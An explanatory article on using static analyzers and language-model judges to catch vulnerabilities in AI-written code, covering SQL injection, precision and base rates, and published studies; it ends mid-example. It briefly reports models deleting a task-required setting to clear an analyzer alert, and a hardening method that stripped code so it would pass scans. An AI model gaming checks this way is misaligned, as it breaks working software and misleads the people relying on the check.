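# Static analyzers and language-model judges as filters for vulnerabilities in AI-written code

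## What a code filter does and how it is scored

AI coding assistants are language models that write code at a user's request, such as the rest of a line, a whole file, or changes to an existing project. This *assistant code* often works but still contains a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the program do something it should not. Developers therefore check the code with an *output filter* before accepting it. Most output filters are either static analyzers, which apply fixed rules to code without running it, or model judges, which are language models prompted to look for vulnerabilities.

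### A vulnerable function and its repair

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an assistant for a Python function that finds a customer's past orders of some product. A plausible answer is:

```python
def find_orders(conn, customer, product):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND product = '" + product + "'")
    return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
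```

Here `conn` is a connection to the shop's database, `customer` is the logged-in customer, and `product` is whatever that customer typed into a search box. The function joins `customer` and `product` to some fixed text to form a query in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with most databases. A search for "lamp" correctly returns the customer's lamps. But the database receives the query as a single string, so it cannot distinguish what the programmer wrote from what the customer typed.

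An attacker can therefore type something that is itself SQL. The name for this is SQL injection, and the attack string in MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry on it in a catalogue that a US non-profit maintains, carries over to the shop almost unchanged: `lamp' OR 'a'='a`. If the customer is dana, the query becomes:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'dana' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after "lamp" closes the product name early, and the rest becomes part of the condition. SQL applies AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition holds for every row and dana receives everyone's orders. MITRE shows that a similar input can delete the table's contents in databases that accept several statements in one string.

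The safe version keeps the query and the values apart:

```python
def find_orders(conn, customer, product):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (customer, product)).fetchall()
```

Each question mark is a placeholder. The database now treats the attack string as a product name and finds no match. The manual for Python's sqlite3 module (Chromium's copy) recommends using placeholders and warns against building queries from strings. Both versions pass a test that searches for "lamp", so such a test can't replace a security filter.

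The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, which gives each kind of software weakness a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, and CWE-798 is a password or key written directly in the source code. MITRE's *New to CWE* describes a weakness as a condition that can contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. For example, if the shop only calls `find_orders` with values from its own fixed lists, the weakness is present but no attacker can reach it. A filter that sees only the function's four lines cannot determine whether an attacker can reach the weakness.

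### Where the filter sits

The earliest point at which a filter can act is on the completion itself, before the programmer sees it. GitHub added such a filter to its Copilot assistant in February 2023. It used a language model to approximate a static analyzer and blocked suggestions with common flaws such as SQL injection and hardcoded credentials, and Copilot then offered a different suggestion. The model could check incomplete fragments, which is harder for an ordinary analyzer. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the analyzer Semgrep after each generated line, but could do so only where the partial program was syntactically valid. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions still lists a filter that blocks insecure code, along with advice to review and test whatever gets through.

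A filter that runs on a finished file can analyze the whole program but not the project around it. Usually, the filter reports problems, the assistant revises the code, and this cycle repeats until the filter finds nothing or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

A filter can also run later still, on a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that teammates review before merging it into the shared project. At this stage the filter can, in principle, check how new code connects to old. It can return the code for repair, block the merge or only warn, and GitHub offers all three options. By default, Copilot's coding agent runs the analyzer CodeQL and a model reviewer on its own work and tries to fix what they find before it requests human review, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026). GitHub extended the CodeQL check to code from Claude and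 OpenAI Codex, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026).

On GitHub, an administrator can set a rule under *Code scanning merge protection* that blocks a merge when a required tool, such as a static analyzer, raises an alert of a chosen severity. The rule applies only if all the lines identified in the alert are within the pull request's changes. GitHub also has a model judge that covers languages CodeQL does not, such as PHP. *AI Scan for pull requests* describes the judge's findings as advisory, and they cannot yet block a merge.

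### Analyzers and judges

A static analyzer checks code against a library of rules. Each alert gives the line of code and the rule it matched, usually with a CWE number. Research on assistant code often uses Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL. Bandit handles only Python. CodeQL can also perform taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without being made safe first. A rule against joined strings in database calls would flag the first version of `find_orders` and pass the second. Analyzers need little enough computing to run on every change, but they can't flag a flaw that no rule covers.

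A model judge receives the code and a question in ordinary language, and answers in ordinary language. It doesn't need a rule written beforehand, so it can in principle detect that a function doesn't check whether the user has permission to call it, a kind of flaw that pattern rules miss. Its verdicts are less predictable than an analyzer's. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as more flexible than analyzers but sensitive to the prompt and the context. Some judges receive only the code in the prompt, while *agentic reviewers* can open files, search the repository and sometimes run code before they answer.

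### Recall, precision and the base rate

To score a filter, researchers run it on samples whose status they already know from experts, tests or proofs. These labels are the *ground truth*. Four quantities matter:

- *Recall* (r) is the share of vulnerable samples that the filter flags.
- The *false positive rate* (f) is the share of safe samples that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable.
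- The *base rate* (b) is the share of all screened samples that are vulnerable.

Recall and the false positive rate describe how the filter treats each kind of code, while the base rate describes the code that comes in. Precision depends on all three. Out of everything screened, a share b·r is vulnerable and flagged, and a share (1 − b)·f is safe and flagged anyway, so

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

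Take an invented filter with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and give it 1,000 samples.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable samples | 500 | 50 |
| Safe samples | 500 | 950 |
| Vulnerable, flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Safe, flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 400 / 450 = 89% | 40 / 135 = 30% |
| Vulnerable, passed | 100 | 10 |

On a benchmark where half the samples are vulnerable, this looks like a good filter. A team whose assistant gets security right 19 times out of 20 would find that seven alerts in ten are false. Nothing about the filter has changed. To get back to 89% precision at the lower base rate, its false positive rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.5%. (The example assumes that r and f stay put when the code changes. In practice they may not, since the safe code in a benchmark can be easier or harder to clear than a team's own.)

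Security researchers have long known that precision depends on the base rate. Axelsson (2000) illustrated this for network intrusion detection with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, uses the same formula to restate precision at the base rate expected in a deployment. Published vulnerability rates for AI-written code vary widely with the task and the test, so a precision figure is of little use without its base rate.

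The formula also implies that a flag makes a vulnerability more likely only if r is greater than f. Analyzers don't always meet this condition. Lunghi and colleagues checked analyzer alerts against BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks running server applications with real exploits. Over three runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 166 working applications, and the published percentages correspond to 68 exploitable ones. The analyzers flagged 57 applications, of which 22 were exploitable. Precision was 38.6%, against a base rate of 41.0%, so picking applications at random would have worked about as well. The analyzers flagged 32% of the exploitable applications (r) and 36% of the safe ones (f).

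Recall alone can overstate how well a filter works just as badly. Lunghi and colleagues found that analyzers had a recall of 93.8% on code from the same DeepSeek model, using labels from GPT-5.1. They tested the code on RiskyPy, which includes only tasks on which analyzers tend to raise alerts. The analyzers flagged almost every program, including, by the same calculation, about 86% of the safe ones.

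Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse measure when vulnerable code is rare. At a base rate of 5%, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) warns against accuracy for this reason. Its example is CodeBERT, an older code model that found only 44% of the vulnerable code in one project, a weakness that was less apparent from its overall score. Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does. For the invented filter, it falls from 0.84 to 0.43 between the two columns of the table. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites a real model whose F1 shifts by more than 36% between balanced and imbalanced versions of the same data.

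Published figures can be hard to compare, partly because some authors use "false positive rate" for the share of *alerts* that are wrong, which is one minus precision. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a benchmark of security scanners, quotes an industry report of a 99.5% false positive rate in this sense for one class of findings in Python applications. In the right-hand column of the table, the false positive rate is 10% by the definition above and 70% by this one.

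The second is what counts as a hit. Lunghi and colleagues count a program as flagged if it draws at least one alert, so an alert about the wrong line still counts as a hit if the program is insecure for another reason. Pellew and Raza require a scanner to report the right file, an acceptable CWE number and a line within ten of the true location. Individual findings provide no obvious list of safe samples, so they also added 120 traps to their ground truth, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are not. In one of them, a login function looks like the first version of `find_orders` but behaves like the second, because it passes user input to a database library that separates values from queries automatically.

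### What each error costs

A missed flaw goes into the product with a clean report. The value of that report depends on the filter's recall. SecEvalPlus, another benchmark in the study by Lunghi and colleagues, targets weaknesses that mostly have no pattern for an analyzer to match. Of 347 working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 62.0% failed a security test, and the analyzers flagged 12 programs in all. Among the 335 programs they did not flag, the insecure share works out to 61.5%, only half a percentage point lower than among all 347.

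Model judges can also give false assurance. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its own code over five rounds using a judge's feedback. The share of programs the judge rated secure rose by 16.0 percentage points, but the share that passed hidden tests of function and security did not rise.

False alarms take up time because someone has to read each alert, trace the code and decide whether the problem is real. More than two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) report false positives as a recurring complaint. False alarms also gradually erode trust. Developers who keep meeting them look less carefully at later alerts, as *QASecClaw* (2026) points out, and then miss real vulnerabilities. Low precision therefore eventually lowers recall in practice. If the team in the right-hand column gives up after half of its 135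 alerts, read in no particular order, it will on average fix 20 of its 50 vulnerabilities, so the filter's 80% recall is in effect 40%.

When the alert goes back to the assistant, no person loses time over it, but the assistant may damage working code to clear it. On BaxBench, one analyzer rule flags a network setting that the task requires. Lunghi and colleagues saw models remove the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction to put the task first.

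People disagree about whether missed flaws or false alarms are worse. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) summarizes a survey by Christakis and Bird in which developers at Microsoft were willing to miss some flaws in return for far fewer false alarms. Pellew and Raza consider missed flaws worse in production systems, because an attacker needs only one. They score scanners with F3, a variant of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The choice between F1 and F3 can reverse a ranking. A scanner with 90% recall and 30% precision beats one with 40% recall and 90% precision by 75 to 42 on F3, but loses to it by 45 to 55 on F1. In Pellew and Raza's own table, the scanner they sell comes first on F3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first on F1.

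## How often assistant code is vulnerable, and how that is measured

How many of a filter's alerts are worth reading depends on the base rate, which is how often the assistant writes vulnerable code, so a team needs a rough estimate of it. Published figures range from about 1% to 90%. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from the tasks researchers set and the methods they use to find flaws.

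### The Copilot studies

In the first months of GitHub Copilot, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, wrote 89 scenarios, each a short unfinished program that Copilot could complete safely or unsafely. One might open a database connection and stop where the query should go. The unfinished programs had no flaws of their own. Copilot completed each one many times, producing 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

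Most of the scenarios targeted weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous. The researchers adapted some from examples in CodeQL's documentation and some from MITRE's catalogue, and made up the rest. They then checked the completed programs with CodeQL, or by reading the code when CodeQL had no suitable query.

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated part of the experiment with a newer Copilot (version 1.77.9225), using 29 scenarios, all in Python. The vulnerable share fell from 36.54% to 27.25% according to their abstract, and from 35.35% to 25.06% according to their introduction. Either way, the average hides large movements in both directions. Adding up their counts for three kinds of flaw, all checked with CodeQL, gives:

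| Vulnerable suggestions | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Hard-coded credentials | 13 of 66 (20%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |

(Deserialization turns stored or transmitted data back into objects in a program. Done carelessly, it lets an attacker's data run as code.)

The drop in hard-coded credentials may be due to the filter that GitHub added to Copilot in February 2023, which targeted this flaw among others. But some of the drop could come from the replication's use of a different CodeQL query for this flaw, because the original query no longer worked with the newer version of CodeQL.

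For four other kinds of flaw, two of the researchers read 141 suggestions by hand. They cross-checked 20 of them and agreed on 18. They looked only for the flaw each scenario targeted, so a suggestion that hashed a password with a weak algorithm could still pass.

Neither study involved a programmer who might spot and reject a bad suggestion. Perry and colleagues included programmers in a 2022 user study of an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex. According to the summary in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), developers with the assistant were more likely to write insecure code and were more confident in the security of its code than of their own. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in a similar study, but the tasks in their study involved pointers and arrays in C, so both results may be right.

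Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, studied code that programmers had already accepted. They collected Copilot snippets from projects on GitHub, ran static analyzers on them and found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets. Majdinasab and colleagues quote an earlier version of the paper, which reported over 35% across several languages. Because code carries no reliable sign of who wrote it, the sample could include only snippets that somebody had labeled as Copilot's, and these may not be typical.

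### Veracode's series

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, publishes the most regular figures for newer models. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four flaws. The flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (an attacker's script ends up in a web page that others open) and log injection (an attacker's text forges entries in a log file).

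Each task is a function with a piece cut out and a comment in its place. In an example from Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), a Python function connects to a database, and the comment asks for the row of the users table that matches a given id. As with `find_orders`, the model can build the query by joining strings or by using a placeholder. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own analyzer then checks the completed function.

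In the July 2026 report, 11 models produced a flaw in about 44% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 68% of its answers secure, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. On October 29, Veracode (2026) announced that the average share of secure answers had risen to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

The announcement gives 68% as the previous high, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% on the same benchmark in October 2025. With 80 tasks, each task is worth 1.25 points, so the record has barely changed in a year. The average has changed more, but Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that this may partly reflect a change in which models were tested, since the firm tested 18 in October and 11 in July.

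Vonk also noticed that the October figures are inconsistent. The published pass rates are 87.4% for cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting and 12.6% for log injection. These average 50.4%, but the overall rate is given as 62%. If each flaw has the same number of tasks, as in July, these figures can't all describe the same 18 models. Even with perfect scores on cryptography and SQL injection, the other two would have to average 24% to reach 62% overall, and their published rates average about 15%.

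The gap probably arises because the breakdowns cover all of the more than 100 models tested since the series began, while the headline covers only the latest batch. The July report has a similar gap, and its headline of 56.3% is exactly the mean of its 11 new models. If so, the very low scores on cross-site scripting and log injection mostly describe older models. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol must have passed at least 46% of those tasks, which is still poor but well above 12%.

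The choice of flaws affects the results as much as the choice of models. Veracode picked these four partly because its analyzer is very accurate on them, so it didn't have to check the results by hand. It left out path traversal, where a user tricks a program into opening a file it shouldn't, because a correct fix depends on what the application should allow. It also didn't test whether the code worked, though a manual check of a small subset suggested that models rarely avoided a flaw by leaving out the risky step.

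Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the July report, says that the tests used raw models without agents, extra tools or human review. It also recommends the firm's own scanning and repair products. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but they cover only a handful of flaws, which Veracode chose and which a scanner finds easily.

### The same code under different instruments

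In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran three analyzers on the same programs, which GPT-4o had written for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 general Python tasks. CodeQL flagged 1% of the programs, Bandit 25% and an analyzer called Bearer 36%. A study that used only one of these analyzers could have reported any of the three figures as the vulnerability rate of GPT-4o's code.

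To see which instrument was closest to the truth, the researchers inspected a small sample by hand. The code came from Mistral-7B, a small open model, after extra training meant to make its code more secure. They also asked two open models from 2024 to judge it. Their published counts cover 42 snippets:

| Instrument | Snippets called vulnerable | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 2 | 5% |
| Bandit | 5 | 12% |
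| Bearer | 15 | 36% |
| Researchers' inspection | 21 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 90% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 42 | 100% |

The analyzers underestimated the rates, and the judges overestimated them. Llama flagged everything, so its answers did not help distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. In one case, Qwen flagged a program for leaking sensitive data through its log, but the program had no logging. Both judges are far behind today's models, and the sample is tiny, so the table is weak evidence of how current judges would do. It does show how much the choice of instrument alone can change the measured rate.

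Expert labels can also be questionable. As an example of a flaw CodeQL missed, Dai and colleagues show a function that runs a shell script supplied by its caller, which was the assigned task. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who can supply the script, which the snippet doesn't show.

Another approach is to attack the code. A test for `find_orders` would first search for "lamp" and check that the right orders come back. It would then search for `lamp' OR 'a'='a` and check that nobody else's orders come back. CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks, tests both function and security this way, and BaxBench does the same for whole server applications. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but the tests can miss vulnerabilities that nobody thought to write an attack for, so the measured rates are better read as minimums.

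Two methods can also give similar vulnerability rates while flagging different code. Attacks succeeded against 41% of the BaxBench applications that Lunghi and colleagues tested, and analyzers flagged 34%, but the analyzers identified the exploitable applications no better than chance.

Attack tests usually count only programs that work, which also changes the rate. Without this requirement, a program that does nothing would count as secure. Dai and colleagues found a case where a method for making code safer had deleted everything except the imports and the function's first line, leaving code that would pass any security scan. When they required programs to pass their functional tests and draw no alert from any of the three analyzers, GPT-4o succeeded on 38% of BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 60% when security didn't count.

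### Seven assistants, two instruments

In a study published in May 2026, Morkonda and colleagues set out to use CodeQL to compare seven assistants, but they also needed a second instrument. The assistants included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Google's Gemini and Amazon CodeWhisperer, and most were well behind the models available at the time. Each received the same 81 requests for Python code, taken from LLMSecEval, a dataset that restates Pearce and colleagues' scenarios in plain English. Each request describes a task prone to one of 12 kinds of flaw.

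CodeQL found no instances of six of the 12 kinds of vulnerability in the 567 snippets. It had no query for three of those six. SQL injection was also among the six, although CodeQL can detect it and had found 23 cases in the Copilot replication, which used closely related scenarios. The researchers don't explain this, but one possible reason is that CodeQL traces untrusted input to the database, and a short snippet may not show where its input comes from.

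They turned to GPT-4o for the missing six. The prompt told it to act as an expert, listed the six flaws, and asked it to report only what it was highly confident about. It reported 436 flaws:

| Found by CodeQL | | Found by GPT-4o | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed sensitive information | 381 | Poorly protected passwords | 210 |
| Hard-coded credentials | 82 | Unrestricted file upload | 130 |
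| Path traversal | 66 | SQL injection | 51 |
| Cross-site scripting | 23 | Unsafe deserialization | 20 |
| Improper input validation | 4 | Missing authentication | 16 |
| Command injection | 3 | Wrong file permissions | 9 |
| **Total** | **559** | **Total** | **436** |

The combined total is 995 flaws. By this count, 73% of CodeWhisperer's snippets had at least one flaw, as did 85% to 90% of each other assistant's snippets.

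If Morkonda and colleagues had used only CodeQL, they would have reported that seven assistants wrote no SQL injection vulnerabilities, which is hard to believe. But GPT-4o reported 51 cases, which may be too many. In discussing these cases, the researchers fault snippets that passed user input as parameters for having no further checks, although the same repair made `find_orders` safe. The conflict is clearer for deserialization, where GPT-4o reported 20 unsafe cases but the researchers found only safe functions, such as `json.loads`, when they reviewed the code.

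They removed duplicate findings by hand but don't report how many findings were wrong. They also never ran CodeQL and GPT-4o on the same kind of flaw, so their results can't show how often the two disagree. GPT-4o graded its own code as well and reported 60 flaws in it, compared with 53 to 69 for the other assistants. These counts show no sign that GPT-4o was lenient toward its own code, but they can't rule out leniency without ground truth.

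CodeQL's total also needs careful interpretation, because a single setting accounts for more than a quarter of all 995 flaws. About 69% of the 381 cases of exposed information, or roughly 260, are snippets that start a web application in debug mode. This is normal on a programmer's own machine but dangerous on a public server, where it can let an attacker run code. CodeWhisperer never turned debug mode on, which partly explains its better score.

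The counting rule also raises the rate. Morkonda and colleagues looked for all 12 kinds of flaw in every snippet, while the Copilot replication looked only for the one each scenario targeted. So although the prompts share an origin, the difference between 27% in 2023 and near 90% in 2026 doesn't mean that assistants got worse.

### What a CodeQL rate cannot show

The problem can be stated with the quantities from the precision formula. If a filter has recall r and false positive rate f, and the base rate is b, then the share of samples it flags is

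q = b·r + (1 − b)·f

Studies that measure vulnerability with an analyzer publish q, but readers usually take it for b. The two are equal only if the missed flaws and the false alarms happen to cancel out. When r and f are known, the base rate can be recovered:

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the hand-checked sample, Bearer flagged 9 of the 21 vulnerable snippets and 6 of the 21 safe ones. That gives r = 0.43, f = 0.29 and q = 0.36, and the formula returns the correct b of 0.5. But because r and f are close, a small change in q changes the estimate a lot. If Bearer flagged 16 snippets instead of 15 in a new sample of the same size, the estimate would be 0.67.

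For a flaw that no CodeQL rule covers, r and f are both zero, so q is zero whatever b is, and the formula for b becomes zero divided by zero. A study that relies on CodeQL alone can't show whether assistants never write such a flaw or write it constantly, and scanning more code doesn't help. Estimating r requires labels from another source, such as expert review or attacks. In the hand-checked sample, CodeQL's recall was 2 in 21.

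Evaluation becomes more circular when someone uses the same scanner to improve the code and to score it. PromSec, one of the methods that Dai and colleagues tested, revises a program until a scanner such as Bandit raises no more alerts. When they applied it to code from DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral on one set of tasks, Bandit's results suggested that the code had become safer, but Bearer's suggested the opposite.

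Copilot's improvement between 2021 and 2023 is open to the same doubt. GitHub's filter imitated a static analyzer, and Majdinasab and colleagues then used a static analyzer to measure much of what was left. The measured vulnerability rate would fall even if the filter had no effect on flaws that analyzers miss. Likewise, if a team blocks every merge until CodeQL's alerts are gone, a CodeQL scan of the merged code will find almost nothing, whatever other flaws the code contains. A model judge creates a similar problem if it overlooks the flaws that the assistant tends to write.

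### Ordinary requests

Pearce and colleagues, Veracode and LLMSecEval all used tasks where an insecure answer is easy to give. That makes sense for comparing models, since a request to sort a list of names would reveal little about their security. But most teams also ask for plenty of code that, like the sorting example, offers few chances for a vulnerability, so these rates are poor estimates of the base rate in the code a filter will check.

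Suppose one request in ten involves a database query, a password or something equally risky. If the assistant writes vulnerable code for 38% of those, the average in Veracode's October test, and the other requests are harmless, the base rate is about 4%. That is close to the 5% base rate at which seven in ten of the hypothetical filter's alerts were false.

Bearer flagged 36% of GPT-4o's programs for BigCodeBench, a set of general coding tasks, but only 25% of its programs for SecCodePLT+, a set of tasks designed to invite flaws. This is probably because Bearer's rules match many things in general code that matter only in some settings, not because GPT-4o writes worse code when the task is harmless. Bearer's most common finding in another model's BigCodeBench code was weak cryptography, with 200 cases. An outdated hash function is a real problem when used to protect a password, but it is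 usually harmless when used only to name a temporary file.

The sample from Fu and colleagues is closer to ordinary use because developers had kept the code in real projects. Its 29.5% rate is still based on analyzer findings, and the code was written with assistants from 2023 or earlier. Human developers also write vulnerable code. A 2023 comparison by Asare and colleagues, cited by Morkonda and colleagues, found that models and human developers did about equally well on security, with small differences between types of flaw.

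The same model's base rate of vulnerable code also depends on how people prompt it. When Morkonda and colleagues requested a function to ping a web address, IBM's watsonx wrote seven lines that passed the address straight to the operating system, so an attacker could add their own commands. When they added the instruction to "validate and sanitize the input", it wrote 36 lines with proper checks. Earlier research they cite found that few developers add such instructions.

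A team can estimate its own base rate by having someone review a random sample of its assistant's code, taken before any filter is applied. This takes a lot of reading. If the reviewer finds 10 vulnerable changes among 200, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%. Over that range, the invented filter, with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, would have a precision from 16% to 44%.

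## How static analyzers decide, and what they miss

In the small sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable snippets. This is consistent with how CodeQL works. For flaws such as SQL injection, it raises an alert only when it can trace untrusted input to a dangerous operation, and a short snippet rarely contains the whole path. Simpler analyzers need less evidence, so they catch some flaws that CodeQL misses but also flag more harmless code.

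### Matching patterns

An analyzer usually starts by parsing the code into a tree that represents its structure. In the tree for `find_orders`, one branch is the assignment to `query`, and below it are the variables and pieces of text that the plus signs join. The tree leaves out spacing and line breaks, so programs that differ only in layout produce the same tree.

A Semgrep rule is itself a piece of code with gaps in it. According to Semgrep's *Stop grepping code*, the tool parses the rule with the same parser as the program, then looks for places where the rule's tree fits. A name with a dollar sign, such as `$QUERY`, matches any expression, but it has to match the same one each time it appears. Three dots stand for zero or more items, such as arguments or statements, as Semgrep's documentation explains. A simplified rule for the shop's flaw might look like this:

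```
$QUERY = $LEFT + $RIGHT
...
return $CONN.execute($QUERY).fetchall()
```

In the first version of `find_orders`, the joined strings match `$LEFT + $RIGHT` and the pattern's last line matches the database call, so Semgrep raises an alert. In the safe version, `query` is a single string with no plus sign and `execute` has a second argument, so neither line of the pattern matches.

This rule works on a four-line snippet because it doesn't depend on who supplies `product`. But it misses the flaw if the assistant builds the same query with an f-string, Python's notation for putting variables inside text, because there is no plus sign. It also flags harmless code if `query` joins two fixed pieces of text, perhaps to break up a long line. Real rules include many variants and exceptions, but somebody has to think of each one.

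Bandit has a similar check, described in *B608*. It looks for SQL-like strings that the program builds from parts, and reports them with low confidence. If the program uses the string in a call to `execute`, the confidence rises to medium. Queries built with Python's `replace` function always stay at low confidence, because harmless uses are common.

Table names cause many harmless matches of this kind. A placeholder can stand for a value but not a table name, so a program that searches either `orders` or `archived_orders` often has to join the name into the query. That is safe if the program picks the name from a fixed list, but a rule that checks only for joined strings will still flag it.

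### Following the data

CodeQL first stores the program in a database, then runs queries on it (Hurlin, 2025, *Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security*). New queries can reuse the same database as long as the program doesn't change.

Queries for injection flaws rely on a graph of how data moves through the program. Its nodes are the parts of the program that carry values, such as expressions, and an edge connects two nodes if a value can pass from one to the other. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes local flow, which stays inside one function, from global flow, which continues through calls to other functions and takes longer to compute.

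Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint analysis adds edges for operations that compute a new value from an old one. After `y = x + 1`, `y` is a different number from `x`, but anyone who controls `x` also influences `y`. Without these edges, the analysis would lose track of the customer's search term at the first plus sign in `find_orders`.

A taint rule specifies where untrusted data enters the program (the *source*), which operations are dangerous (the *sinks*) and which operations make data safe (the *sanitizers*). The analyzer raises an alert if it finds a path from a source to a sink that doesn't go through a sanitizer. Semgrep supports such rules too, but according to its documentation, only the Pro version can follow data from one function into another.

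To test `find_orders` this way, the analyzer also needs the code that calls it. Suppose the shop's website uses Flask, a Python web framework:

```python
@app.route("/search")
def search():
    conn = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    rows = find_orders(conn, session["customer"], request.args["product"])
    return render_template("orders.html", rows=rows)
```

The path then has four steps:

1. The search term enters at `request.args["product"]`. CodeQL treats data from Flask requests as a source.
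2. The call passes it to `find_orders`, where its name is `product`. Only global flow includes this step.
3. The plus signs make it part of `query`. Only taint analysis includes this step.
4. `conn.execute(query)` sends the query to the database, which is a sink.

There is no sanitizer on the path, so CodeQL can report the flaw and list the steps. In the safe version, the search term reaches `execute` only as a separate value and never becomes part of the query text. GitHub's help page for the CodeQL rule, *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, has a similar pair of examples, plus a third in which the programmer uses a placeholder but puts quotation marks around it. GitHub marks this as bad because most database libraries add their own quotation marks, and the extra pair makes an injection possible again.

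### Why an analyzer stays silent

If `search` is missing and CodeQL scans `find_orders` alone, it finds no source, because `product` is a parameter and nothing in the snippet shows where its value comes from.

A user reported this problem with a similar function on GitHub, in *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*. Bandit had flagged the function, but CodeQL had not. A CodeQL maintainer replied that the code only built a string and returned it, which is safe unless the string contains data that a user controls and the program then runs it as a query. After the user posted more details, the maintainer also found that CodeQL had no model of the data tables in pandas, a popular Python library.

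Snippets that build a query without running it may be another reason CodeQL found no SQL injection in the code that Morkonda and colleagues collected.

Hurlin built a small web application to show what happens when CodeQL has no model of a library. The application passes text from a web request to sarge, a little-used Python library that runs shell commands. When Hurlin sent `ls`, the server ran it and listed its files, so an attacker could have run almost any command. CodeQL's standard Python queries raised only one alert, about an unused variable. CodeQL relies on models of what each library does instead of analyzing the library's source code, and its standard collection had none for sarge. Hurlin then wrote a query that defined the first argument of `sarge.run` as a sink, and CodeQL reported the whole path from the web request to that argument.

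An analyzer may not treat a source in the code as untrusted. By default, according to Hurlin, CodeQL treats data as untrusted only if it arrives over a network, not if it comes from a local file or the terminal. The reasoning is that someone who can change files on the machine already has a lot of control over it. But if the shop imports a price list emailed by a supplier, the file is local even though its contents came from outside the shop. Users can change this default.

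Static analyzers can also miss a flaw when a sanitizer doesn't work. An example rule in Semgrep's documentation accepts any call to a function named `sanitize_input` as a sanitizer, and Semgrep doesn't test whether the function works. If an assistant wrote a `sanitize_input` that did nothing, the rule would still treat its output as safe.

In another example from Dai and colleagues, a function copies a spreadsheet. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, first wrote it safely with pandas. After the researchers applied CodeGuard+, a method meant to make the model's code more secure, the model instead joined the two file names into a shell command. If the destination were `copy.xlsx; rm -r reports`, the command would copy the spreadsheet and then delete the `reports` folder.

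The function is dangerous only if an attacker can choose the file names, but a warning about it is useful either way, since the model could write the function without a shell command. The function from the same study that runs its caller's shell script has to use a shell.

When an analyzer scans a function in isolation, it has to assume that the parameters are either safe or untrusted. If it assumes they are safe, it misses every flaw whose source lies outside the function. If it assumes they are untrusted, it flags every helper function that puts a parameter into a query or a file path, including those that only ever receive fixed values. Determining which assumption is correct requires information from the rest of the project. This problem affects benchmarks of short snippets more than checks on a pull request, where the analyzer can usually scan the whole project.

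Even when the analyzer has the whole project, its graph is an approximation. No analyzer can determine, for every program, whether untrusted data will reach a given operation. GitHub lists practical obstacles, such as function calls whose target isn't known until the program runs, and variables that share the same memory, so changing one changes the other.

### Flaws without a general pattern

In the examples so far, the flaw is something dangerous that the code does. It can also be something the code leaves out. Suppose the assistant writes a page that shows a single order:

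```python
@app.route("/orders/<int:order_id>")
def show_order(order_id):
    conn = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    row = conn.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
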